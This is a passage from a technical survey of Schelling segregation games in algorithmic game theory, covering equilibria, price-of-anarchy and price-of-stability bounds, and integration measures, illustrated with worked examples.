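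The result also depends on agents on a graph not counting themselves. Agarwal and colleagues mention a variant in which they do, as users of a shared resource do. The red agents on the star would then have utility 1/2 instead of 0. The blue agent at the centre would have 2/100, but she would have 1/2 on a leaf with a red agent at the centre, so she would agree to swap and the bad equilibrium would disappear.

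### The worst equilibrium in jump and swap games

The table gives the price of anarchy for connected graphs where every type has at least two agents and no agent is stubborn. Agarwal and colleagues proved all of these bounds except the upper bound of 3 for two equal groups in swap games, which Bilò and colleagues lowered from 4.

| | Jump games | Swap games |
|---|---|---|
| Two types of any size | grows in proportion to n | grows in proportion to n |
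| Two types of equal size | between 3 and 4 | between 2.058 and 3 |
| k types of equal size, k at least 3 | between 2k − 1 and 2k | unbounded |

In a jump game, some empty node has at least one occupied neighbour, because the graph is connected. In an equilibrium no agent would do better by jumping there, so each agent's utility is at least what it would be at that node.

Suppose there are 50 red and 50 blue agents, and the empty node has six red and four blue neighbours. In equilibrium, the 44 red agents who do not live next to the empty node must each have utility at least 6/10. The other six must each have at least 5/9, because an agent who moves there from a neighbouring node no longer counts as a neighbour. Similarly, each blue agent must have at least 4/10, or 3/9 if they live next to the empty node. These bounds sum to about 49.5, slightly less than half of the best possible welfare.

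The welfare of any equilibrium is at least the size of the smallest group minus one. With k groups of m agents each, the price of anarchy is therefore at most km/(m − 1). This bound equals the 2k in the table when m = 2 and approaches k as the groups grow. With 80 red and 20 blue agents, equilibrium welfare is at least 19, so the price of anarchy is at most 100/19, or about 5.3. An equilibrium can therefore be as bad as the one on the star only if one group is very small.

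With two agents of each type, the price of anarchy can be almost as high as the bound allows. Suppose two red and two blue agents live on a graph whose central node has four leaves and two branches of two nodes each. If each colour takes one of the long branches, every agent has utility 1 and the welfare is 4. If instead a red agent takes the centre and the other three agents take leaves, she has utility 1/3, the other red agent has 1 and the blue agents have 0, so the welfare is 4/3. Nobody can gain by jumping, because every empty node has either the red agent in the centre or nobody beside it. The ratio of the two welfares is 3.

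A different argument works for swap games with two types. If a red and a blue agent who are not neighbours swap places, the red agent's new share is 1 minus the blue agent's old share, because all the blue agent's neighbours are either red or blue. Likewise, the blue agent's new share is 1 minus the red agent's old share. Both gain exactly when their old shares add up to less than 1, so in equilibrium the shares of any such pair add up to at least 1. If the two agents are neighbours, the sum can fall below 1 by at most 1/d, where d is the smaller of their numbers of neighbours.

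Bilò and colleagues pair every member of the smaller group with a member of the larger one, using agents who are not neighbours wherever possible. If x members of the smaller group are left over once the non-neighbours are paired, each must be a neighbour of every agent left over from the larger group, so d is at least x and the x remaining pairs fall short by at most 1 in total. Welfare is therefore again at least the size of the smaller group minus one. For two equal groups, the ratio is at most 2(n + 2)/n, which is 3 for four agents and 2.04 for a hundred.

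Agarwal and colleagues found the lower bound of 2.058 on the price of anarchy in a game with 18 agents. A red agent sits at a hub linked to nine leaves, each holding a blue agent, and to one member of a clique of the other eight red agents. The red agents in the clique each have utility 1, the red agent at the hub has 1/10, and the blue agents have 0, so welfare is 8.1. Welfare would rise to 16.675 if the red agent at the hub swapped places with a blue agent on a leaf, but the red agent refuses because it would lose its 1/10.

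The pairing argument fails with three types, because a blue agent's neighbours who are not blue may be green instead of red. In an example by Agarwal and colleagues, the price of anarchy is unbounded even though each of the three groups has two members. Three nodes form a triangle, and each has a leaf attached to it. The triangle holds a red, a blue and a green agent, and their leaves hold a blue, a green and a red agent, respectively. Every agent has a utility of 0. The red agent on the triangle wants the green agent's node, which is next to the other red agent, but the green agent would still have no green neighbour after the swap. All other swaps that somebody wants fail for the same reason. If each colour had a triangle node and the leaf attached to it, welfare would be 4.

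Stubborn agents can cause an unbounded loss even with only two types. For example, if four agents sit on a path in the order red, blue, red, blue, and the first two are stubborn, both mobile agents have a utility of 0. Swapping would raise the blue agent's utility to 1/2 but leave the red agent's at 0, so the red agent does not agree. Agarwal and colleagues show that, in both kinds of game, the ratio is at most 4 for two types if each type has the same number of stubborn agents and the same number of mobile agents, with at least two mobile agents per type.

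### The best equilibrium

Even the best equilibrium can fall short of the optimal welfare. In a swap game by Agarwal and colleagues, a large hub is linked to two smaller hubs and to many leaves of its own. For example, the large hub could have 199 leaves and each small hub 100, with 201 agents of each colour. If the red agents take the large hub, all its leaves and one leaf of a small hub, and the blue agents take the rest, welfare is about 401.

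The red agent on the stray leaf can trade places with the blue agent at the other small hub, which raises the red agent's utility from 0 to 1/101 and the blue agent's from 100/101 to 1. But the 100 blue agents on that hub's leaves now have a red agent as their only neighbour, so their utility drops from 1 to 0. Welfare falls to about 301, and no equilibrium of this game has more than 301.5. The ratio of the optimal welfare to the best equilibrium welfare approaches 4/3 as the graph grows, so the price of stability of swap games with equal groups is at least 4/3.

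For jump games with two equal groups, Agarwal and colleagues found an example with a ratio of 34/33, and Kanellopoulos and colleagues later raised the lower bound to about 2. The price of anarchy, which measures the worst equilibrium, is at most 2m/(m − 1) for two groups of m agents, so the new lower bound is close to this limit when the groups are large.

On regular graphs, the best equilibrium of a swap game is always optimal, so the price of stability is 1 for any number of types. Let Φ be the number of links between agents of the same type. Every node has δ neighbours, so a swap that raises both agents' shares of same-type neighbours also raises the number of such neighbours each has. Each swap therefore increases Φ, which makes Φ a potential function. Social welfare is 2Φ/δ, because each of these links adds 1/δ to the utility of each agent it connects. An assignment that maximises Φ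 is thus both an equilibrium and a social optimum.

For example, let eight agents sit on a ring in the order R B R B R B R B. Nobody has a neighbour of her own colour, so Φ is 0. The agents in positions 1 and 4 swap, and both their shares rise from 0 to 1. The order is now B B R R R B R B, and Φ is 4. The agents in positions 6 and 7 then swap, which raises each of their shares from 0 to 1/2. The ring is now B B R R R R B B, with Φ = 6 and a welfare of 6. This is the optimum, since a ring with both colours must have at least two mixed links.

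The agents might also have started in the order B B R R B B R R. Every agent then has a share of 1/2, and the shares of any red agent and any blue agent add up to 1, so nobody swaps. Welfare is 4, and the ratio is 1.5.

### Thresholds and favourite places

The idea of counting links comes from earlier work with thresholds. Chauhan, Lenzner and Molitor (2018) studied agents who care first about their own-type share, up to a threshold τ, and second about living close to a favourite place. Agarwal and colleagues report that Chauhan and colleagues identified thresholds at which moves on rings and regular graphs lead to an equilibrium. Chauhan and colleagues also claimed that agents without favourite places have an equilibrium on every graph, but the trees of Agarwal and colleagues are counterexamples.

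Those counterexamples need a high threshold. With two types, the swap game with ten agents has no equilibrium for any τ above 2/3, and the jump game has none for any τ above 3/4. By this report's own calculation, the swap game does have an equilibrium at τ = 2/3. In it, red agents occupy the top node, M1, M2 and both leaves of M1, and blue agents occupy the other nodes. Two thirds of the top agent's neighbours are red, so she is content. The only discontented agents are the red agent at M2 and the two blue agents on her leaves. She gains nothing by trading places with either of them, because her only neighbour would then be blue.

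Echzell and colleagues (2019) dropped the favourite places and allowed more than two types. They proved that swaps on a regular graph always end, after at most as many swaps as the graph has links, because each swap adds at least one link between agents of the same type. They also considered agents who compare their own type only with the largest other type among their neighbours.

### The shape of the graph and the length of a move

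Real neighbourhoods are seldom perfectly regular, and Bilò and colleagues examined how much irregularity the results allow. If the numbers of neighbours differ by at most one across the graph, every swap still raises Φ, and the limit on the number of swaps stays the same. With a difference of two, the results no longer hold in general. In the ten-agent tree, the six leaves have one neighbour each and the other four nodes have three, and the game has no equilibrium.

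Grids are the usual model of a city. If each inner node has four neighbours, every sequence of swaps ends, even though corner nodes have only two neighbours and other border nodes three. If the eight surrounding nodes count as neighbours, as on Schelling's board, an equilibrium always exists for two types of agent, but swaps can cycle. Bilò and colleagues give an example near a corner, where four swaps among four agents restore the original pattern of colours.

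The price of anarchy of swap games is also bounded on regular graphs, where every node has the same number of neighbours, δ. With two types of at least two members each, it is at most 2 + 1/⌊δ/2⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. This bound is 2.5 for four neighbours and 2.25 for eight, however unequal the groups are. On grids with four neighbours, the price of anarchy is 2. A star is the opposite of a regular graph, since its centre has n − 1 neighbours and every other node has one.

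Bilò and colleagues also study *local swaps*, in which only neighbours can trade places. Schelling had suggested that people might move only short distances, and they may want to stay close to their job or a school. Having fewer possible moves makes stability easier. On a tree, a local equilibrium always exists, and can be built by filling the tree from the leaves upwards, one colour after another. Everyone below a given agent then has her colour or an earlier one. If she traded places with a neighbour of an earlier colour just below her, she would find nobody of her own colour there, so she refuses. On grids with eight neighbours and two types, local swaps always end, although unrestricted swaps may not.

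However, bad assignments can also become stable. Suppose a graph has two hubs, one with 48 leaves and the other with 49, and a single node that links the hubs. The construction is from Bilò and colleagues, and the numbers are calculated here. A red agent is on the first hub with blue agents on its leaves, and a blue agent is on the second hub with red agents on its leaves. The connecting node is blue, so there are 50 agents of each colour. The agent on the connecting node has utility 1/2, the one on the second hub has 1/50, and all the others have 0, so welfare is 0.52. This assignment is stable because no two neighbours both gain from trading places. If blue agents had the first hub, its leaves and the connecting node, and red agents had the rest, welfare would be 99.48, about 191 times as much.

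If agents could swap over any distance, a blue agent on a leaf of the first hub would trade places with a red agent on a leaf of the second, and each agent's utility would rise from 0 to 1. With unrestricted swaps, the ratio for two groups of 50 is at most 2.04.

Such extreme losses occur only on graphs with hubs. On large four-neighbour grids, Bilò and colleagues found that restricting agents to local swaps raises the price of anarchy only from 2 to about 2.5.

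## When agents want something other than more of their own type

Almost all the ratios so far were derived by assuming that agents want a larger share of their own type, at least up to a threshold. Researchers have replaced this assumption in several ways, mostly for games on graphs. Some replacements change which assignments are stable, while others barely affect how agents move and mainly change the ratio.

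### Counting oneself among the neighbours

In the usual jump game, a red agent with no blue neighbours is as happy with one red neighbour as with ten. *Modified Schelling Games* changes this by counting the agent herself as a neighbour but not as a friend, so an agent with d neighbours, f of them of her own type, has utility f/(d + 1). A red agent with no blue neighbours then has utility 1/2 with one red neighbour and 2/3 with two.

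With this utility, agents can have a reason to jump even if they are all red. Each agent wants as many neighbours as possible, and every improving jump adds at least one link between agents, so n agents reach an equilibrium after at most n(n − 1)/2 jumps.

Suppose ten red agents can live in a clique of ten nodes or on a long path attached to it. If they sit on the path in pairs, with two empty nodes between pairs, everyone has utility 1/2. Nobody moves, because no empty node has more than one occupied neighbour. Welfare is 5, compared with 9 in the clique. The ratio of 1.8 equals 2 − 2/n, the price of anarchy for n agents of a single type. The loss arises only because no agent can start a large group alone. The price of stability is between 15/14 and 3/2. Maximising welfare is NP-hard even with one type, because it would determine whether the graph contains a clique of n nodes.

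With two or more types, improving jumps can cycle in the same kind of chase among three homes as in the previous section. *Modified Schelling Games* leaves open whether an equilibrium always exists. When an equilibrium exists, the price of anarchy for k types of equal size is exactly 2k, provided each type has at least two agents. In the usual jump game, it approaches k as the number of agents per type grows.

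An example worked out here, with 31 red and 31 blue agents, reaches the factor of 4. A red agent sits at a hub, surrounded by all 31 blue agents. Ten of the blue agents each have one more neighbour, a red agent who is also adjacent to two red agents on leaves. The hub also connects to two empty cliques of 31 nodes each. The 30 outer red agents have utility 1/2, everyone else has 0, and welfare is 15. At an empty node next to the hub, a red agent would get 1/2 and a blue agent 0, so nobody moves. If each colour filled a clique, welfare would be 60. In the usual game, a red agent would have a share of 1 at that empty node, so red agents with a share of only 2/3 would move there.

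For unequal groups, the price of anarchy is 2n(n − k)/(n + 2). With 2 red and 98 blue agents this is about 192, roughly twice the ratio of 97 for the star with 100 agents in the usual game.

### Accepting some types more than others

Kanellopoulos and colleagues put the types in an order, such as young singles, couples, families and retired people, and let agents tolerate nearby types more than distant ones. A list of numbers, which starts at 1 and never rises, gives an agent's tolerance for her own type, the next type, the one after that and so on. Her utility is her average tolerance for her neighbours. If the list is 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0, a young single whose neighbours are another young single, a couple and a retired person has utility (1 + 2/3 + 0)/3 = 5/9.

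With two types, tolerance hardly changes behaviour. If a red agent's tolerance for blue neighbours is 1/2 and a share s of her neighbours are red, her utility is s + (1 − s)/2, which rises with s. She therefore ranks homes as she would without tolerance, except that she now prefers any neighbour to none. The equilibria are the same apart from those with isolated agents.

The ratio changes nonetheless. For k types of equal size, Kanellopoulos and colleagues show that the price of anarchy is at most

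$$\frac{kn}{Tn-k},$$

where T is the sum of the tolerances in the list. For two groups of 50, the bound is 2.04 if the colours do not tolerate each other and 1.35 if their tolerance is 1/2. The lower figure reflects higher utility in mixed neighbourhoods, since the agents still make the same choices. The best equilibrium need not be better than the worst. For two types, the price of stability is at least 2/T, which is also the limit of the upper bound as n grows.

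With three or more types, tolerance does affect moves. Suppose a young single has one single and one family as neighbours and could move next to one single and one couple. If only singles count as friends, both homes are worth 1/2. If her tolerance is 1 for singles, 1/2 for couples and 0 for families, the new home is worth 3/4 and she moves.

When tolerance decreases linearly from 1 for an agent's own type to 0 for the most distant type, the price of anarchy is at most 2n/(n − 2), or about 2 for large n, regardless of the number of types. For four types and many agents, a construction by Kanellopoulos and colleagues gives a ratio of 12/7, or about 1.71 (calculated for this report). If agents accept only their own type, the corresponding price of anarchy is 4.

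If agents' tolerance for the next type is any value below 1, some tree has no equilibrium. With three types, a tolerance of 1 for the next type guarantees an equilibrium on every tree.

### Wanting an ideal mix when homes are full

In *Tolerance is Necessary for Stability* (Bilò, Bilò and colleagues, 2022), agents swap homes and all have the same ideal share of their own type, like Zeiler's agents on shared resources. An agent counts herself in her share, and her utility falls from 1 at the ideal to 0 at shares of 0 and 1. If the ideal is 1/2 and utility is linear on each side of it, shares of 1/4 and 3/4 both give utility 1/2.

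Whether an equilibrium exists depends on whether the ideal is above one half. Take a ring of six homes with three red and three blue agents. An agent's share is 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on her two neighbours. If the ideal is above 1/2, she prefers 2/3 to 1/3 and 1/3 to 1. The following argument, worked out here, shows that no assignment is stable:

- In the order R R R B B B, the middle red and middle blue agents have utility 0. They trade places, which gives each a share of 1/3 and leaves the colours alternating.
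- In the alternating order everyone has 1/3. A red agent and a blue neighbour trade places, and both get 2/3.
- The order is now B R R B R B, the only other possibility up to rotation and reflection. The fourth and fifth agents have 1/3, and by trading places they get 2/3. This restores the blocks of three.

If the ideal is 1/2 or lower, a share of 1/3 is at least as good as 2/3, so the alternating order is an equilibrium.

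Bilò and colleagues proved that swaps always end when the ideal is at most 1/2 and no two agents' numbers of neighbours differ by more than one. The reason is easiest to see when every agent has δ neighbours. When a red and a blue agent trade places, the number of own-type agents around each of them changes by the same amount. Let their shares before the swap be s for the red agent and s′ for the blue one, and suppose the number rose for both. The red agent's new share would be at least 1 − s′, which is worth no more than s′ when the ideal is at most 1/2. (The share s′ is as far above 0 as 1 − s′ is below 1. Utility is 0 at both ends, and the ideal is at least as close to 0 as to 1.) So the red agent's new utility would be at most the blue agent's old one. By the same argument, the blue agent's new utility would be at most the red agent's old one, so they could not both have gained. Every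 improving swap therefore reduces the number of links between agents of the same type, which rises with every swap when agents want more of their own type.

An ideal of exactly 1/2 also guarantees an equilibrium on every bipartite graph, one whose nodes fall into two sets with links only between them. All trees are bipartite, including the ten-agent tree that had no equilibrium in the previous section. If the five blue agents are on leaves and the red agents are everywhere else, each blue agent has one red neighbour. Her share is then 1/2, which is her ideal, so she never wants to trade.

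Bilò and colleagues count the agents with at least one neighbour of the other colour instead of adding up utilities. Their ratios divide the highest possible count by the count at an equilibrium. By this measure, the price of anarchy is at most min(Δ, n/(b + 1)), where Δ is the largest number of neighbours that any node has and b is the size of the smaller group.

On a ring, Δ is 2, and an example calculated here comes close to that bound. Suppose 20 blue and 40 red agents live on a ring and the ideal share is 1/2. If every third agent is blue, all 60 have a neighbour of the other colour. Suppose instead that the blue agents sit in ten pairs, with one red agent between each pair and the next, and the other red agents sit together. Then only 31 agents have a neighbour of the other colour. Every blue agent has a share of 2/3, which is as good as any on a ring, so nobody trades. The ratio is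 60/31, or about 1.94.

The best equilibrium is often much better than the worst. On regular graphs with two equal groups, the price of stability is 1 when the ideal share is between 1/(δ + 1) and 1/2. It is 2 on bipartite graphs with an ideal share of 1/2, but on arbitrary graphs it can grow at least in proportion to the square root of n times the ideal share.

### Wanting an ideal mix when some homes are empty

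Vacancies remove most of these guarantees. *Single-Peaked Jump Schelling Games* (Friedrich, Lenzner and colleagues, 2023) uses the same utility but lets agents jump to empty homes. One of its examples has two red agents and one blue agent in five homes on a ring, with an ideal of 1/2 or more. When the blue agent lives between the two red ones, her share is 1/3, so she jumps to an empty home next to only one of them, where it is 1/2. The other red agent now has no neighbours and a utility of 0, so she jumps to the blue agent's free side, which puts the blue agent between two red ones again. In every other assignment, someone has no neighbour of the other colour and can jump to get one, so this game has no equilibrium.

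Friedrich and colleagues construct cycles of improving jumps for every ideal share, even on regular graphs. For an ideal of 1/2, one empty home is enough to create such a cycle. The argument for swaps does not work for jumps because empty homes do not count as neighbours, so the size of an agent's neighbourhood varies even where every home has the same number of links.

Equilibria do exist on some graphs, such as those with a large enough set of homes with no links between them. But it is NP-hard to decide whether improving jumps from a given starting assignment can reach one. The bound on the price of anarchy is the same as for swaps, again measured by the number of agents with a neighbour of the other colour. The price of stability can be almost as high, so even the best equilibrium can fall well short of the optimum. On a ring with a single empty home, the price of stability is 1.

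Agents who want the smallest possible share of their own type are easier to handle on shared resources. Alimi and colleagues show that their potential function also works for such agents.

### Types as points on a scale

Income, age and political opinion do not divide people into a few types, so *Schelling Games with Continuous Types* (Bilò, Bilò and colleagues, 2023) gives each agent a number and a cost that depends on how far her neighbours' numbers are from hers. If an agent earns 50,000 a year and her neighbours earn 40,000, 55,000 and 90,000, her cost depends on the differences of 10,000, 5,000 and 40,000. The paper studies three versions of this cost.

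- The average difference is about 18,300.
- The largest difference is 40,000.
- The cutoff cost is the fraction of neighbours whose difference exceeds a fixed limit. With a limit of 20,000, it is 1/3.

If agents care about the largest difference, improving swaps end on every graph. When a swap raises a bystander's cost by making Ana her neighbour, the bystander's new cost is the difference between her and Ana, so Ana's new cost is at least as high. But the swap lowered Ana's cost, so the bystander's new cost is below Ana's old one. If we list all costs from highest to lowest, the first entry to change therefore always decreases.

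An equilibrium is also easy to construct by numbering the nodes level by level outwards from any starting node and placing the agents on them in order of income.

For the average and cutoff costs, Bilò and colleagues show that swap equilibria always exist on regular graphs but not on all graphs. With only two different incomes, both costs reproduce the original game with red and blue agents. If agents jump and regard isolation as the worst outcome, none of the three costs guarantees an equilibrium on every graph. Under the largest-difference cost, however, jumps eventually end if every home has more neighbouring homes than there are empty homes in the graph, because no agent can then be isolated.

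In simulated swaps on a 50-by-50 grid of homes, costs based on the average or the largest difference led to strong segregation, while the cutoff cost led to more mixed neighbourhoods.

*Metric Hedonic Games on the Line* (De la Haye, Soheil and colleagues, 2026) applies the same three costs to groups instead of neighbourhoods. In its example, runners of different paces join a limited number of training groups. Suppose a runner can join a group whose members differ from her by 1.4 on average and by at most 3, or one whose members all differ from her by exactly 2. She chooses the first group if she cares about the average difference and the second if she cares about the largest.

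Stable groupings always exist for all three costs, whether runners switch groups alone or trade places. Groups are easier to analyze than graphs because groups do not overlap. Moves can still cycle, and De la Haye and colleagues note that this happens for the average cost even with two groups.

The price of anarchy is unbounded for groups. Suppose there are two coaches, two runners with a pace of 4 and two with a pace of 5. If all four train with the same coach and nobody wants to run alone, no one leaves, although two separate pairs would have a cost of 0. When the optimal cost is 0, any positive cost makes the ratio infinite, so the ratio is a poor measure of how serious the loss is.

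De la Haye and colleagues report that on graphs, the price of anarchy for swaps grows in proportion to n when cost is the average or largest difference, and is unbounded in nearly all other cases. The price of stability for swaps is 1 with average and cutoff costs, both for groups and on regular graphs. For groups, the price of stability is above 1 for swaps with the largest difference and for solo moves with the average.

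The best grouping need not put similar people together. In an example worked out for this report, runners with paces 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6 must form a pair and a trio, and each wants to minimize the largest gap between their own pace and a groupmate's. Pairing 4 with 6 gives those two runners a gap of 2 each and the others none, for a total of 4. Pairing 4 with a 5 gives all five runners a gap of 1, for a total of 5. Both groupings are stable against trades, but in the one with the lower total, only the fastest and slowest runners have a gap.

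### Sharing a set-up cost with one's own class

People may also seek out their own type to save money. *Resource Allocation Games with Multiple Resource Classes* (Ofer and Tamir) studies users who choose among m identical servers to stream films. A user's class is the film she wants. Her cost is the number of users on her server plus her share of U, the cost of storing her film there, which she splits with the other users there who want it. Unlike a family in the Schelling Resource Selection Game, she cares how many users of her own type are present, and users of other types hurt her only by adding to the crowding.

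An equilibrium always exists, because this game can also be written as one of Rosenthal's congestion games, in which each user uses two resources, the server and the copy of her film on it. If U is a whole number no larger than about n, play ends after at most a constant times n⁴ steps.

Suppose 100 users want the same film, there are two servers, and U is 100. If all the users are on one server, each has a cost of 101, with 100 for load and 1 for storage. A user who moved to the empty server would have a cost of 1 for load and 100 for storage, which is also 101, so she stays. If 50 users were on each server, each would have a cost of 50 + 2 = 52.

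Ofer and Tamir compare the highest cost of any user, not the total cost. By this measure the price of anarchy is at most m, and some games come arbitrarily close to that bound. It is also at most one more than the size of the smallest class. If only one person wants some film, her cost is all of U even at the optimum, which limits how much worse an equilibrium can be. The price of stability is between 2 − 1/m and 2.

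### What each assumption leads to

In the table, k is the number of types. The ratios for a single type, equal groups and graded tolerance are based on total utility. Those for an ideal mix are based on the number of agents with a neighbour of the other colour, those for scales are based on total cost, and those for set-up costs are based on the highest cost of any user.

| What agents want | Do equilibria exist? | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
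|---|---|---|---|
| Many neighbours, one type, jumps | always | 2 − 2/n | 15/14 to 3/2 |
| Many own-type neighbours, equal groups, jumps | open | 2k | at least 4/3 for two types |
| Graded tolerance, equal groups, jumps | not on every tree | at most kn/(Tn − k) | at least 2/T for two types |
| Ideal mix, swaps | on almost regular graphs if the ideal is at most 1/2 | at most the smaller of Δ and n/(b + 1) | 1 on regular graphs with equal groups and an ideal from 1/(δ + 1) to 1/2 |
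| Ideal mix, jumps | not even on every ring | same bound as for swaps | can be almost as high |
| Neighbours close on a scale, swaps | always for the largest difference, on regular graphs for the others | proportional to n, unbounded for the cutoff | 1 on regular graphs for average and cutoff |
| Group members close on a scale | always | unbounded | 1 for swaps with average or cutoff |
| Sharing a set-up cost with one's class | always | m | 2 − 1/m to 2 |

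### What surveys say people want

Bilò and colleagues (2022) cite the General Social Survey, which has questioned Americans regularly for about fifty years. In 1982, 54 per cent of Black respondents said they would most like to live in a neighbourhood that was half Black and half white, while 14 per cent chose one that was all Black. Among all respondents, about 78 per cent of them white, the share who favoured or were neutral about living where half their neighbours were Black rose from 57 per cent in 1988 to 82 per cent in 2018.

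The 1982 answers support an ideal mix near one half, but not the assumptions that everyone has the same ideal or that a neighbourhood entirely of one's own type is worth nothing. The later answers fit a threshold at least as well. In 2018 only 33 per cent were in favour and about 49 per cent were neutral, as we would expect of people who mind only being outnumbered. Neither set of answers suggests that most people want as many of their own type as possible. However, people may act differently from their answers when they choose a home or a school.

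For continuous types, the 2023 paper by Bilò and colleagues cites economic research in which people's happiness depends on how their income compares with their neighbours'. This supports treating income as a scale, but not the assumption behind all three costs that people mind poorer neighbours as much as richer ones. The cases for graded tolerance and for counting oneself rest on plausible examples, not surveys.

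The most popular survey answer in 1982 was an ideal of one half, which lies exactly on the boundary between stability and instability in swap games. Agents with this ideal eventually stop swapping on every regular graph, but with an ideal slightly above one half, even six agents on a ring may never stop. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases using surveys that offer only a few broad mixtures.

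## Judging outcomes by integration instead of satisfaction

Social welfare measures how satisfied people are, so it increases with separation when people prefer their own type. For example, with τ = 1 and free access to at least two schools, every impact-aware equilibrium completely segregates the schools by colour, and the price of anarchy is 1, its ideal value.

Gadea Harder and colleagues write that the social optimum of their game is maximally segregated, which may be undesirable in schools, and that diversity would be a better measure there. This criticism fits high thresholds best. In the miniature city, where τ = 1/2, the segregated and mixed schools had the same welfare, so the measure did not favor segregation.

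### Two ways to count mixing

Agarwal and colleagues call an agent *exposed* if she has at least one neighbour of another type, and call the number of exposed agents the *degree of integration*. They chose this simple count because several indices in the sociological literature assume two types and a very regular layout. Bilò and colleagues used the same count for agents who want an ideal mix. Another measure is the number of *colourful edges*, the links that join agents of different types.

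In the earlier example, four red and four blue agents on a ring of eight homes trade places to get a larger share of their own type. The figures are this report's own calculations.

| Order on the ring | Equilibrium? | Welfare | Exposed agents | Colourful edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R B R B R B R B | no | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| B B R R B B R R | yes | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| B B R R R R B B | yes | 6 | 4 | 2 |

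The game has no other equilibria apart from rotations. The order with one block of each colour ranks first by welfare but last by both integration measures. The price of anarchy is 6/4 = 1.5 and the price of stability is 1 when measured by welfare. They are 2 and 1 by degree of integration, and 4 and 2 by colourful edges.

On a regular graph, each colourful edge lowers welfare by the same amount, so ranking assignments by their number of colourful edges exactly reverses their ranking by welfare. The best equilibrium of a swap game on such a graph is also the social optimum, so it has the fewest colourful edges of any assignment.

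Both counts also apply to shared resources, where all users are neighbours. An agent is exposed if her resource has a user of another type, and a resource with R red and B blue users has RB colourful edges. In the six-agent example, the social optimum has five exposed agents and six colourful edges, while the impact-aware equilibrium has six exposed agents but only four colourful edges. The two measures can therefore rank outcomes differently from each other and from welfare.

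Counting exposed pupils can overstate integration, because one blue pupil among 500 red ones makes everyone in the school count as exposed even though the school is barely mixed. Counting colourful edges favours large groups. A school with 100 pupils of each colour has twice as many colourful edges as two schools with 50 of each have between them, although the mixture is the same.

### Equilibria among people who prefer their own type

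In jump games, where agents can move to empty homes, even the best equilibrium can have no integration. Agarwal and colleagues show this with a tree whose top home is linked to two middle homes, each linked to its own leaf. Two red and two blue agents live there, so one home is empty.

- If M1 is empty, the agent on the leaf below it, say a red one, has no neighbours. The other red agent has no red neighbour either, so she jumps to M1 to join her. The same argument covers M2.
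- If the leaf below M1 is empty and M1 has a red agent, the other red agent has at least one blue neighbour. She jumps to the empty leaf, where her only neighbour is red.
- If the top home is empty and M1 and M2 have agents of the same colour, either of them jumps to the top to be next to the other. If M1 is red and M2 is blue but the leaves have the opposite colours, the red agent on the leaf below M2 has a share of 0. She jumps to the top, where she has 1/2.

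The only remaining possible equilibrium leaves the top home empty, with a red pair on one branch and a blue pair on the other. Every agent has a share of 1, so welfare is at its maximum of 4 and the price of anarchy by welfare is 1. No agent is exposed, whereas a mixed pair on each branch would expose all four. The integration price of stability, which divides the highest possible degree of integration by that of the most integrated equilibrium, is therefore 4/0. The same construction with one branch per type makes it unbounded for any number of types.

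In swap games every home is occupied, so on a connected graph each type has at least one exposed agent. With k types, the integration price of anarchy is therefore at most n/k, and Agarwal and colleagues found games that reach this bound. For two types, the price of stability is also n/2. Suppose a top home is linked to two hubs with 49 leaves each, and there are 51 red and 50 blue agents. In the only kind of equilibrium, the red agents have the top home, one hub and its leaves, and the blue agents have the rest, so only two agents are exposed. If a blue agent were on a leaf of the red hub, for example, it would trade places with a red agent on a leaf of the blue hub.

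Only the agent at the top and the one at the blue hub are exposed in this equilibrium. If each hub had the opposite colour to its leaves, all 101 agents could be exposed, so the ratio is 101/2 = 50.5. The equilibrium's welfare is about 100.5 out of a possible 101.

Paths allow more mixing. *Swap Stability in Schelling Games on Graphs* (Agarwal, Elkind and colleagues, 2019) studies paths where each type has at least two members. The worst equilibrium can still leave only 2k − 2 agents with a neighbour of another type, but the integration price of stability is at most 9/4. A planner can alternate short blocks of different types, because any arrangement in blocks of two or three is an equilibrium. Each agent already has a neighbour of her own type, so she could gain only by moving between two agents of her type or to an end of the path. Any home between two agents of her type belongs to another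 of them, and the agents at the ends won't swap because their only neighbour is of their own type.

An example with six red and three blue agents shows that the bound of 9/4 cannot be improved. All nine agents are exposed in the order R B R R B R R B R. In an equilibrium, the three blue agents must sit together, because a lone blue agent would trade places with a red agent who has a blue neighbour elsewhere. At most two blue and two red agents are then exposed. If there are many agents of every type, the bound falls to about 3/2.

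Finding a highly integrated assignment is also hard. Agarwal and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a planner can expose everyone, even with two types. They start from the vertex cover problem, which asks whether a given number of nodes can be chosen so that every link has a chosen node on at least one end. They add a new node for each link, joined to both its ends, and provide as many blue agents as there are nodes to choose. Placing the blue agents on a vertex cover exposes everyone, and any placement that exposes everyone yields a vertex cover. The problem is hard because the numbers of red and blue agents are fixed. A planner who could pick the numbers could expose everyone by taking a tree that connects all the homes and colouring its levels alternately red and blue.

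### When agents want neighbours of other types

People may also value diversity, as some of the survey answers in the previous section suggest. *Diversity-seeking swap games in networks* (Li, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) studies three kinds of agents that value it. Suppose a red agent's neighbours are one red, two blue and one green agent.

- A *binary* agent wants at least one neighbour of another type. Her utility here is 1.
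- A *difference-seeking* agent counts her neighbours of other types. Her utility is 3.
- A *variety-seeking* agent counts the other types among her neighbours. Her utility is 2.

For these agents, satisfaction and integration largely coincide. The total utility of binary agents is the degree of integration, and that of difference-seeking agents is twice the number of colourful edges. The average utility of variety-seeking agents is what Li and colleagues call *neighbourhood variety*. Their fourth measure, *evenness*, measures how balanced neighbourhoods are. For each agent, they square the number of neighbours of each type and add the squares. Four neighbours of four different types give 4, two of each of two types give 8, and four of one type give 16. Evenness is 1 divided by the sum of these figures over all agents.

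For all three kinds of agents, swaps end on every graph after at most half as many swaps as the graph has edges, because each swap adds at least two colourful edges (edges between agents of different types). When two difference-seeking agents swap, each gains at least one neighbour of another type. Binary and variety-seeking agents swap only if each has neighbours of her own type and would have none in her new position, so their swaps also add at least two colourful edges.

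We also derive from this that an assignment with the most colourful edges is always an equilibrium. The price of stability by that measure is therefore 1 on every graph, for all three kinds. Li and colleagues state this for difference-seeking agents when there are more types than any home has neighbours.

When agents prefer neighbours of other types, the worst equilibria are also more integrated than when agents prefer their own type, provided the types are about equal in size. Two agents of different types who both lack a neighbour of another type would trade places, so at equilibrium only one type can have such agents. With t types, at least about (t − 1)/t of all agents therefore have a neighbour of another type, and the integration price of anarchy is at most about t/(t − 1), which is 2 for two types and 1.11 for ten.

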